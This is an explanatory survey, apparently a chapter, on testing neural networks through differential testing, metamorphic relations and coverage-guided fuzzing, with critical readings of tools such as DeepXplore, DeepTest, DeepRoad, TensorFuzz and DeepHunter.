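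The coverage target is also a doubtful signal for when to stop testing. DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage of the digit networks with nine seeds, in under eight seconds. It needed 35 seeds for ImageNet and six for PDF files. But these figures leave out the fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. In LeNet-5, those layers hold most of the neurons. A tester who followed this rule would stop after about nine digits, although the same tool found hundreds of disagreements when it had 2,000 seeds. If the fully connected layers are included, a search for full coverage might never end, because all 10,000 digits in the test set together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

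Pei and colleagues also used disagreement to find polluted training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on the normal digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the polluted one as 1. The researchers searched the training set for the images most similar to these and correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. This is good evidence that a disagreement can be traced to its cause. However, detecting pollution this way requires a second network trained on clean data, and in this experiment anyone with both training sets could have compared the labels directly. The 95.6% figure also does not show how many correctly labelled images the search would flag.

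### From disagreement to error

If an input has exactly one right answer and two networks give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. A tester can conclude this without a label. The disagreement does not show which network is wrong, so DeepXplore uses the majority's answer as the label for retraining.

The ticket program meets the condition of a single right answer because the price list determines every total, but driving often does not. Foretellix, a company that works on testing automated vehicles, pointed out in its 2017 blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* that a car can sometimes turn either left or right. Two correct systems may also differ slightly on when it is safe to start a turn. A disagreement is then only a possible error, and a person has to check each one. Steering networks output an angle, and two of them will hardly ever produce exactly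 the same number, so the tester also has to choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

The search makes this condition harder to meet. A network's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. In the example above, A's boundary is x₁ = x₂ and B's is 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.65. The networks disagree on pictures between the two boundaries. Any two networks with different boundaries have such a region, and gradient ascent reaches it efficiently.

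Pei and colleagues measured how similar two networks have to be before the search fails. They compared LeNet-1 with variants of itself, averaging over 100 seeds. When the training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, DeepXplore needed about 616 steps to find a disagreement. With one additional filter per layer, it needed about 70. The search failed to find a disagreement within 1,000 steps only when the training sets differed by a single image. They presented this as a strength of the tool, and it is one for finding differences. But it also means that a tester should expect thousands of disagreements from almost any pair of networks, good or bad. The value of these disagreements depends on whether a person can still see the right answer in the generated images. The researchers told Foretellix that DeepXplore also found disagreements when it started from random inputs, but that the results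 did not look like real images.

### Programs that fail together

Comparing the networks' outputs cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but did not consider it significant in practice. They reasoned that developers mostly build and train their networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Software engineers had relied on the same assumption decades earlier. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and do so independently, they fail together on only one in a million. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agree.

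Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

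Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two of the programs, one from each university, failed on 2,297 and 936 inputs. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected under independence.

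The shared failures came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line and forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work separately. They did not blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

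The experiment weakens the case for comparing two or three versions more than the case for comparing many. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure. The count also includes inputs on which two programs failed in different ways, and comparing those two would have caught these failures too.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recently repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the agents the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, despite coming from different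 agents and being in different programming languages. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### Networks that err together

Networks trained for one task usually have more in common than the students' programs did, because they often learn from the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how consistently pairs of networks err on the same images. For two networks with accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance alone would make both right or both wrong on a share c_exp of the images. They compared this with the observed share c_obs:

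c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 for networks that err independently and 1 for networks that err on exactly the same images. The sixteen ImageNet networks in the study were more consistent with one another than human observers were. The highest value, 0.793, came from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, although these two networks differ greatly in depth and design. To see what such a value means, take two networks that are each wrong on ten images out of a hundred. If they were independent, they would both be wrong on one image. With κ at 0.793, they are both wrong on about eight.

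Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found the same tendency in 66 ImageNet classifiers, including networks from the VGG and ResNet families that DeepXplore was tested on. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the share of images on which two classifiers were both right or both wrong was about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Language models also often agree when both are wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Comparing image networks would still reveal some of these shared errors, since two networks can choose different wrong classes. But these results don't fit the low odds that Pei and colleagues assumed.

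Pei and colleagues gave a more careful reply to Foretellix's related question of whether inputs that fool one network would also fool the others. They answered that some do but many do not, and that differential testing aims to find those that do not. DeepXplore therefore finds errors that at least one network avoids, and it won't help with a situation that every developer forgot, such as Foretellix's example of a tsunami. Pei and colleagues added in a later version of the paper that a local gradient search can never guarantee the absence of errors.

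On ordinary data, disagreement can still be a useful estimate of how often networks are wrong. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same data, using different random seeds. They found that the share of new images on which a pair disagreed nearly equalled the networks' error rate. But disagreement is not a complete oracle, because it misses the errors that both networks make in the same way. Suppose two networks are each wrong on ten images out of a hundred, disagree on ten, and choose the same wrong class whenever both are wrong. They then share five errors, which comparing their outputs does not detect.

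The estimate also depends on calibration, meaning that the networks' predicted probabilities match how often their predictions are correct. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased and as the inputs moved away from the training data. DeepXplore selects inputs on which networks disagree and also alters them, so the estimate cannot be used to support its results.

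### Comparing a network with itself

Differential testing also requires a second network for the same task, which a developer may not have. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) still compares two networks, but it uses an image generator to search for inputs on which they disagree, so it needs neither access to their internals nor a supply of seed inputs.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, dispensed with the second network. Their tool gives one network an image and a slightly altered copy. As with adversarial examples, the alteration is meant to be too small to change the right answer, so two different answers reveal an error. The objective resembles DeepXplore's:

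obj = Σ cᵢ − c + λ · Σ nᵢ

Here c is the probability of the original class, the cᵢ are the probabilities of the next most likely classes (four by default), and the nᵢ are the activations of ten chosen neurons. DLFuzz keeps altered images as new seeds if they raise neuron coverage and stay close to the original.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six of DeepXplore's image networks, using 20 images for each. DLFuzz produced on average 339% more misclassified inputs, with changes about 90% smaller. On the digits, the distance between the original and the altered image was about 0.27, against 8.26 for DeepXplore, whose changes were plainly visible. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 images that DLFuzz generated and found none that now showed something different. This directly supports the assumption behind the oracle, though the tool's developers did the checking themselves.

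DLFuzz's higher count is weaker evidence because DLFuzz can produce several altered versions of one image, whereas DeepXplore moves to the next seed after each success. On one digit network, DeepXplore got 20 inputs from the 20 images and DLFuzz got 47, so at least some of those 47 were variants of the same image. The choice of neurons also seemed to matter little. Picking the neurons that earlier tests had activated most often worked about as well as picking those they had activated least often.

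DLFuzz compares one network's answers to an image and a slightly changed copy, rather than two networks' answers to the same image, so it avoids the problem of networks that share mistakes. But it finds an error only if the change alters the network's answer. If the network mistakes a school bus for an ostrich both before and after the change, DLFuzz reports nothing. The inputs it reports fit the definition of adversarial examples, and Guo and colleagues called them that.

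## Metamorphic testing: checking how outputs change when inputs change

DLFuzz relies on one rule, that a change to the input too small to notice should not alter the output. In metamorphic testing, testers also write rules for noticeable changes, such as doubling a ticket order. Each rule is called a *metamorphic relation*.

For every angle x, sin(x) = sin(180° − x). Suppose a programmer computes the sine as x − x³/6, with x in radians, and forgets the remaining terms of the series. For 30° the program returns 0.4997, which looks about right. For 150° it returns −0.373. The two results should be equal, so the tester knows the program is wrong without looking up either sine. But the same program satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every angle, because both of its terms change sign with x, so a tester who checked only that relation would have missed the error.

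Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, give a general form for a program p:

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x

Here f is the change to the input and g is the change that the output should show. In the first sine relation, f(x) is 180° − x and g leaves the output unchanged. In the second, f and g both reverse the sign. Other relations are inequalities, such as the doubling rule for ticket orders.

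### From binary search to learning algorithms

According to *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and Sanchez, 2016), programmers had used identities like these to check numerical software for years. Chen, Cheung and Yiu turned the practice into a general method and named it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They started from the observation that testers usually throw away tests that a program passes, although the results can suggest new tests.

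One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and continuing in the half that must contain the number. The faulty version skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position 6. Its neighbours, 18 and 40, must then be at positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither is in the list. Another is a program that finds shortest paths. Its answer for a large road map is hard to check, but if every road runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A.

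Murphy and others brought the method to machine learning in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). They identified six simple kinds of change to the data, which Murphy lists in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (2008): adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling them, reversing their order, removing some and adding some.

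*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) lists eleven relations for classifiers and uses them to test two algorithms in Weka, a popular open-source package. *k-nearest neighbours* finds the k training examples closest to a new one and gives it their most common label. *Naive Bayes* estimates how probable the new example's values are in each class, weights this by how common the class is, and picks the most probable class.

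For each relation, Xie and colleagues asked whether every correct implementation must satisfy it. If so, a violation proves that the code has a defect. If not, a violation only shows behaviour that a user might not expect. Under one relation, deleting a class other than the predicted one should not change the prediction, but a correct k-nearest-neighbours classifier can violate this. If k = 7 and three neighbours have label A, two have B and two have C, the classifier predicts A. When C is deleted, the next two nearest examples replace the Cs, and if both are Bs, the prediction changes to B by four votes to three.

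Weka's nearest-neighbour code violated only relations of this weaker sort, but its naive Bayes code also violated relations that Xie and colleagues considered necessary. One cause was that Weka rounds every value of a feature to a multiple of the average gap between the feature's values. For the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the average gap is 2.67, so 5 becomes 5.33 and 7 becomes 8. Adding 2 to every value should not change the prediction, but the 5 and the 7 are then 7 and 9, which Weka rounds to the same number, 8.

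Another cause is more debatable. Weka adds one to the count of every class, so with eight training examples and six possible labels, a label that never occurs still gets a probability of 1/14. Xie and colleagues listed this among the defects but also suggested making it optional, and statisticians often add one to counts on purpose. Whether it is a defect depends on which version of naive Bayes Weka was supposed to implement.

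They also planted defects in the code. The relations caught 19 of 24 mutants of the nearest-neighbour program and 20 of 26 mutants of naive Bayes. Seven of the eleven missed mutants could not have been caught with these inputs and relations. Ordinary accuracy checks missed some of the same defects. On the easiest data, five faulty versions of naive Bayes had the same 0.07% error rate as the original. One nearest-neighbour mutant overwrote the running sum of the distance at each step, so only the last feature counted, but its error rate was still just 1.55%. This is good evidence that a learning program can score well despite containing a bug.

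*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) extended this kind of code check to ResNet, a deep image network, and proved some of the relations it used. A trained network can fail even when all the code is correct, because its weights are wrong for the task. Relations that test for this have to come from knowledge of the task, and nobody can prove them from an algorithm.

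### Driving footage in artificial rain and fog

The best-known example is *DeepTest*, a tool by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017). They used it to test three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had done well in a competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network takes images from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs a steering angle of up to 25° to either side, which the software rescales to between −1 and 1.

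DeepTest alters images from real footage in nine ways. It can change the brightness or contrast, shift, enlarge, slant, rotate or blur the picture, or add fog or rain. It picks two alterations at random, with random strengths, and applies both to an image. If the result activates neurons (above a threshold of 0.2) that no earlier image had activated, DeepTest keeps it as a test and as a new starting point, and tries the same alterations again. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image.

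The guided search raised coverage efficiently. In Chauffeur's image-processing part, 100 original images covered 46% of the neurons, 7,000 copies with one alteration each raised this to 75%, and the guided search reached 88% with 254 images. Tian and colleagues justified using coverage by showing that it varied with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. These correlations do not link coverage to errors, and the team compared guided and unguided images by coverage, not by the number of mistakes each set exposed.

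The obvious relation says that the angle should be the same before and after the alteration. Tian and colleagues rejected it as too strict, since a car can safely take slightly different angles. They accepted an altered image i if

(hᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where hᵢ is the angle a human driver chose, tᵢ is the network's output for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The formula compares the output with a human label and not with the network's earlier output, so it needs labelled footage, which metamorphic testing can normally do without.

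The tolerance is also wide, and it grows with the network's own error. Taken on the rescaled range, Chauffeur's MSE of 0.06 gives an allowed deviation of √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or about 14°, when λ = 5. The same λ allows Rambo 12.5° and Epoch, the least accurate of the three, almost 18°.

For single alterations, Tian and colleagues added a filter. They counted violations only for alterations that changed the average squared error by at most 0.03, on the grounds that a large rotation, for example, can change the right answer. The filter has a cost, because it also discards any harmless alteration that a network handles badly on most images. The number of violations depended heavily on λ:

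| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Single alterations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The 6,339 erroneous behaviours that the paper reports are the sum of the middle row. Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of them. The total would be 39,690 with λ = 1 and 3,464 with λ = 10.

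Tian and colleagues looked through the violations at λ = 5 and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms. The share was 8% for single alterations and under 1% for fog. They called this check of their own tool subjective and approximate.

### Generated snow

Zhang and colleagues thought DeepTest's simulated weather was too crude to show whether bad steering was caused by the network or the image. The fog looked like smoke laid over a darkened picture, and the rain was a set of lines.

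Their tool, DeepRoad, uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on sunny Udacity footage and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. The system learns to translate a picture from either collection into a shared internal description, and to draw that description in the style of the other collection. It needs no matching photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. DeepRoad then compares a network's steering angle on the original picture with its angle on the generated one. For three Udacity networks, these were the numbers of images on which the two angles differed by more than 10° or 40°:

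| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are odd because every difference above 10° was also above 40°, although the steering angles in this footage only range from 25° left to 25° right. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Autumn did badly because it lacks a memory of earlier frames. However, Autumn uses the motion it computes between frames rather than the frames themselves, and DeepRoad redraws each frame separately. Small differences in how DeepRoad draws neighbouring frames could register as violent motion, in which case many of these violations would come from the generator. Individually, DeepRoad's pictures were more realistic than DeepTest's, but Zhang and colleagues supported this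 with sample images and did not measure it.

### Stray points in a laser scan

A test of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, used a relation with a firmer basis. Apollo uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Before a neural network looks for obstacles, a filter is supposed to discard all points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. Two researchers therefore reasoned that adding a few points outside that area should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles found in the original scan and O′ is the set found after adding points, then O ⊆ O′ should hold.

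In each of three experiments, they took 1,000 frames of Baidu's own recordings and added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points outside the drivable area. A frame normally has more than 100,000 points. To keep the check simple, they counted a violation only when the total number of obstacles fell.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
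| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

In one frame, adding ten points was enough to stop the system from detecting a pedestrian it had detected before. The researchers reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018, and the Apollo team confirmed it nine days later.

This relation follows from Baidu's description of the filter, so a violation shows that the software doesn't do what its makers intended. It is harder to tell from the violation rates how dangerous the software is. Counting obstacles misses cases where a real car disappears and a phantom one appears, while an obstacle that disappears may itself have been a phantom. The test also left out the part of Apollo that tracks objects from frame to frame, which might compensate when an obstacle is missed in a single frame. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, later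 found that Apollo's camera-based detection was also inconsistent when they changed the brightness of parts of the scene.

### When the relation is wrong

A violation of a metamorphic relation indicates an error only if the relation holds for that input. Suppose a tester checks a digit classifier with the rule that rotating an image should not change the answer. The rule holds for a 6 rotated by ten degrees, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. The test then reports an error for a network that correctly answers "9" but passes a network that still answers "6". Even a perfect network would fail on every 6 and 9 rotated this way. An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so no answer is correct for that image.

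The tester can limit the rotation angle, as the fuzzer DeepHunter limits its mutations, or write a better relation in which a half turn swaps 6 and 9. Both remedies are harder for road scenes. DeepTest shifts images by up to 100 pixels, which resembles moving the camera sideways. But a car that has drifted to one side of its lane should steer back, so the correct steering angle changes with the shift. One of the false alarms Tian and colleagues show is an image shifted by 50 pixels.

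The tolerance causes a similar problem. On a wide bend, any steering angle from 4° to 10° might be safe, while on a narrow bridge only angles from −1° to 1° are safe. Suppose fog changes a network's output from 5° to 9° on the bend and from 0° to 3° on the bridge. Only the change on the bridge is unsafe, but a tolerance of 2° flags both changes, and DeepTest's 14° flags neither. No single tolerance flags only the unsafe change, because the safe one is larger. A tester would need a safe range for each scene, which is nearly the full oracle that the method was supposed to replace.

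Even relations for program code can be too broad. Xie and colleagues state that a classifier's answer should stay the same when any subset of the features is multiplied by a constant, but their proof for nearest neighbours covers only the case where all of them are multiplied. Suppose a new example is at (0, 0), and two training examples with different labels are at (2, 0) and (0, 3). The first is nearer. If the tester doubles only the first feature, that example moves to (4, 0) and the second becomes nearer, so a correct program that uses plain distances violates the relation as stated.

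### Finding relations automatically

Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2022) noted that people still choose most relations by hand, which takes detailed knowledge of both the program and the problem. Hasan (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software*, looked for ways to detect whether shuffling, adding to or multiplying a function's inputs has a predictable effect. Duque-Torres and colleagues examined a method by Kanewala and others that trains a classifier to predict which relations from a fixed list apply to a program. The classifier uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which its statements can run.

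That graph is nearly useless for a trained network because, like line coverage, it does not depend on the weights. Recording which relations a network already satisfies doesn't help either, since the list would describe the network's present behaviour, including its mistakes.

Testers therefore still tend to derive relations for trained networks from knowledge of the subject, and automate only the checking. *From Principles to Practice* describes such checks on a network that analyses satellite images of land, with 5,000 altered pairs for each of four relations. One relation specified which way the output should move as a standard index of green vegetation rises. The network violated it in 47.2% of cases despite good overall accuracy. Violation rates for the other three were between 9.1% and 21.4%. Extra training on altered images, together with a rule that forces the final output to obey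 the vegetation relation, cut the overall rate from 24.1% to 3.8%. Because the rule guarantees that the vegetation relation holds, this drop is weak evidence of how many more parcels the network now gets right.

Most relations for driving networks require the output to stay the same, so a network that always steers straight ahead would satisfy them. *Must-change* relations would catch it, because they require the output to change when the test alters something the answer depends on. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds on text problems to detect models that repeat a memorised answer after a condition has changed.

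## Fuzzing trained networks

A metamorphic relation specifies what to check after altering an input, but testers cannot try every possible alteration. DeepTest narrowed the search by keeping the altered images that activated new neurons and altering those again. Fuzzers for ordinary programs, such as AFL and libFuzzer, had long worked this way and found many serious bugs.

### The loop on an ordinary program

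Suppose the theatre's website checks a four-letter voucher code one letter at a time, and the line that applies the voucher contains a bug:

```
def redeem(code):
    if code[0] == "G":
        if code[1] == "O":
            if code[2] == "L":
                if code[3] == "D":
                    crash()
```

The fuzzer starts with a *seed input*, here the code TEST, in a collection called the corpus. It picks a random input from the corpus, replaces one random letter to make a mutant, runs the program on the mutant and records which branches the program takes. If the mutant reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the mutant.

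TEST fails the first check. The fuzzer eventually tries GEST, which passes that check, and keeps it. From GEST it can reach GOST, then GOLT, then GOLD. Each mutation has a 1 in 104 chance (four positions times 26 letters) of putting the next required letter in place. Because the fuzzer also mutates older entries in the corpus, the four steps take about 104, 208, 312 and 416 tries, or 1,040 in all. Guessing whole codes at random would take about 457,000 tries, and changing one letter of TEST at a time without keeping any of the results would never reach GOLD.

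Each step has a counterpart for a trained network:

| Step | Ordinary program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A file or a string | An image or text from the network's task |
| Mutation | Change random characters | Add noise, change the brightness, rotate |
| Run | Record the branches taken | Record the activations |
| Keep the mutant if | it reaches a new branch | its activations are new under some criterion |
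| Report the mutant if | the program crashes | the output breaks a rule set by the tester |

The last step, recognising a failure, changes the most. A crash is obvious, but a network returns an answer for every picture, so the tester has to supply an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the answer is wrong. DLFuzz, for example, compares a network's answers before and after a tiny change to the picture.

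### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, looked for a criterion that would be cheap to compute, would work for any type of network and would be hard to exhaust. Neuron coverage failed the last condition, since about 25 random digit images can activate nearly every neuron of a digit classifier. Treating every unseen combination of activations as new would be no better, because almost any image produces one. They therefore count an input x as new if its activation vector a(x) is farther than a set distance L from every stored vector v:

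‖a(x) − v‖ > L for every stored v

Suppose the tool tracks two neurons, L is 2, and the seed's activations are (1, 1). A mutant with activations (2, 2) is √2 ≈ 1.4 away from the seed, so the fuzzer discards it. Another mutant, at (4, 5), is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away and joins the corpus. Later mutants join only if they are more than 2 away from both stored vectors. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 would not distinguish these three inputs, because each activates both neurons.

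The result depends on L, since the fuzzer would keep both mutants with L = 1 and neither with L = 6. Comparing each mutant with every stored vector would be slow, so TensorFuzz uses *approximate nearest-neighbour search*, which quickly finds a stored vector that is probably the closest. If it misses the closest one, the fuzzer may store an input that isn't new, which does little harm.

Distances between hidden activations, like neuron coverage at thresholds above 0, depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. If the second neuron's scale were ten times as large, the seed would be at (1, 10) and the first mutant at (2, 20), about 10 apart, so the mutant would count as new. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the *logits*, the final scores that a network converts into probabilities. A logit's scale is not arbitrary, because changing it changes the probabilities. But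 the fuzzer then looks for new outputs and no longer measures how much of the network's interior the tests have exercised.

TensorFuzz picks recent seeds more often, on the grounds that they are more likely to lead to something new. The chance of picking a seed added at time tₖ is proportional to e^(tₖ − t), where t is the current time. For three seeds added one step apart, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%, from newest to oldest.

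#### Numerical errors and lower-precision copies

In their first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for inputs that make a calculation return "not a number" (NaN). They trained a digit classifier to 98% accuracy with a deliberately careless implementation of the loss. Such code can multiply zero by the logarithm of zero. No image in the MNIST data set triggered an error, but TensorFuzz found an input that did in each of ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

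The second TensorFuzz experiment tested *quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network runs faster or fits on a phone. A digit classifier cut from 32 bits to 16 agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then added noise to test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found a disagreement for 70% of the images it tried, while random search with the same number of mutations found none.

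These are the clearest results in favour of guidance, but the random baseline may have had a further disadvantage. Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether random search could mutate its own mutants. If it always started from an original image, it had the same handicap as the voucher fuzzer that keeps nothing. The experiments would then show that accumulating changes helps, but not that activation distance is a good way to choose which mutants to keep. A fairer baseline would keep mutants at random.

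Rounding to 16 bits usually changes a network's scores only slightly, so the rounded and original versions probably disagree only on images where two classes are almost tied. Such an image exposes a real difference between the versions, but it may reveal more about the original network's decision boundary than about damage from rounding.

In a smaller test on a text generator, TensorFuzz produced six of ten forbidden words in 24 hours, while random search produced one. In the published version of *TensorFuzz*, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) also used the method to find broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. The researchers had not planted these faults, but they were in ordinary code, not trained weights.

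### DeepHunter

TensorFuzz changes images only by adding noise. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses mutations designed to preserve an image's meaning, so that the seed's label still applies. It accepts a mutant if only a few pixels change, by any amount, or if many pixels change by a limited amount each.

Huawei (2019) published a fuzzer based on DeepHunter that uses limits of 2% of the pixels and 20% of the brightness range to decide whether a mutated image is still valid. For a digit image of 784 pixels, it is meant to accept a mutant that changes up to 15 pixels by any amount, or more pixels if each changes by less than 51 of 255 brightness steps. But Huawei's code reverses the pixel-count comparison. It applies the brightness limit to mutants that change few pixels and accepts any mutant that changes 16 or more, so an image of pure noise would pass as a valid version of a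 digit.

According to Xie and colleagues, 98% of DeepHunter's mutants kept the meaning of their seeds in the best result. They also tried four ways of choosing seeds and five coverage criteria. Choosing seeds for diversity generally mattered more than choosing recent ones, both for raising coverage and for finding errors, which goes against TensorFuzz's practice of favoring new seeds.

DeepHunter achieved higher coverage than TensorFuzz and DeepTest and found more errors, and more varied ones. It also helped find errors in quantised networks when it used criteria that reward activations outside the training range. Xie and colleagues reported in the abstract for their conference talk that DeepHunter found four times as many of these errors as TensorFuzz on MobileNet, a compact image network, but the published abstract omits this figure.

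Neither comparison isolates the effect of coverage. DeepHunter differs from TensorFuzz in its mutations, its choice of seeds and its coverage criteria, and any of these could explain the additional errors. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (2019) replaced random choice with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which concentrates on choices that have worked well so far. It also mutates small regions instead of whole images, so it too made more than one change.

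### What coverage feedback adds

A fuzzer's mutations determine which inputs it can reach, and its failure check determines which of those inputs count as errors. Coverage feedback only affects which mutants the fuzzer mutates again. To measure coverage feedback's contribution, a researcher has to keep the mutations, the failure check and the budget the same and change only the rule for keeping mutants.

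*CAGFuzz* (2019) justifies coverage feedback by arguing that adversarial examples that add no coverage only enlarge the data set and crowd out more useful seeds. Its example is a network of 100 neurons in which an original image activates 32 and the altered one activates 35. The altered image must therefore activate at least three neurons that the original did not, but earlier tests may already have activated them. If the network misclassifies the altered image, the tester has found an error whether or not coverage rises.

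Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, kept the mutations the same and varied the coverage condition. They tested YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on photographs of crowds. An altered image counted as a failure if the network's detection score fell to 60% or less of its score on the original (30% in a stricter version). For some sets of failures, they also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the network on each set and measured the average improvement in its score relative to the original network:

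| Retrained on failures from | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | Clean images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural alterations | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural alterations | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial attack | Clean images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial attack | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

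The networks retrained without the coverage condition did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. These differences are too small to show that coverage does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Each figure in the last column averages only two networks, and the two averaged to give 63.5% improved by 58.3% and 68.6%. The study compared each image's coverage only with that of its original, not with that of everything the tool had already tried, so it is better evidence about which failures are useful for retraining than about how to search for them.

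Results from a different kind of system are more directly relevant to the search. MDPFuzz, which Pang and others presented in 2022, tests *policies*, programs that choose one action after another, for example to drive a simulated car. It alters the starting situation, runs the policy, and keeps the altered start if the policy earns a lower total reward than before or if the resulting sequence of situations is unlike earlier ones. The second rule is the coverage feedback, although it doesn't involve neurons. Pang and others found more failures with this rule than without it.

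In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rewrote the tool and tried it on seven tasks with a range of settings. In most cases, the version without coverage feedback found more failures. They also found that the original code included a version without feedback for only one task, and that this version still computed the coverage scores before ignoring them. If the original comparison used such code, the version without feedback wasted part of its twelve-hour budget computing those scores, which could explain the earlier result.

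The version that did better still had a signal to guide its search, because it kept starting situations that lowered the reward. A falling reward shows that the policy is getting closer to failure. An image classifier provides a similar signal, because the probability of the correct class falls as an image approaches the decision boundary. The voucher program has no such signal apart from its branches, which is why coverage helps there. NaN errors are like the voucher bug because, as Odena and Goodfellow pointed out, there is no straightforward way to measure how close an output is to NaN, so a search can't simply follow a gradient towards one. The case for coverage feedback is therefore stronger for numerical errors than for misclassified images.

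### Newer fuzzers

*Themis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced neuron coverage with sensitivity, the total change in the neurons' activations when noise such as raindrops is added to an image. Its tool adjusts the strength of the noise to maximize this change, because large internal changes tend to alter the network's answer. It found on average 3.78 times as many errors as four earlier techniques, including DeepXplore's. However, Huang and colleagues counted the errors when each technique had reached 100% on its own coverage measure. A technique that reached 100% quickly would have tested fewer inputs, so the comparison does not show which technique finds more errors with the same number of inputs.

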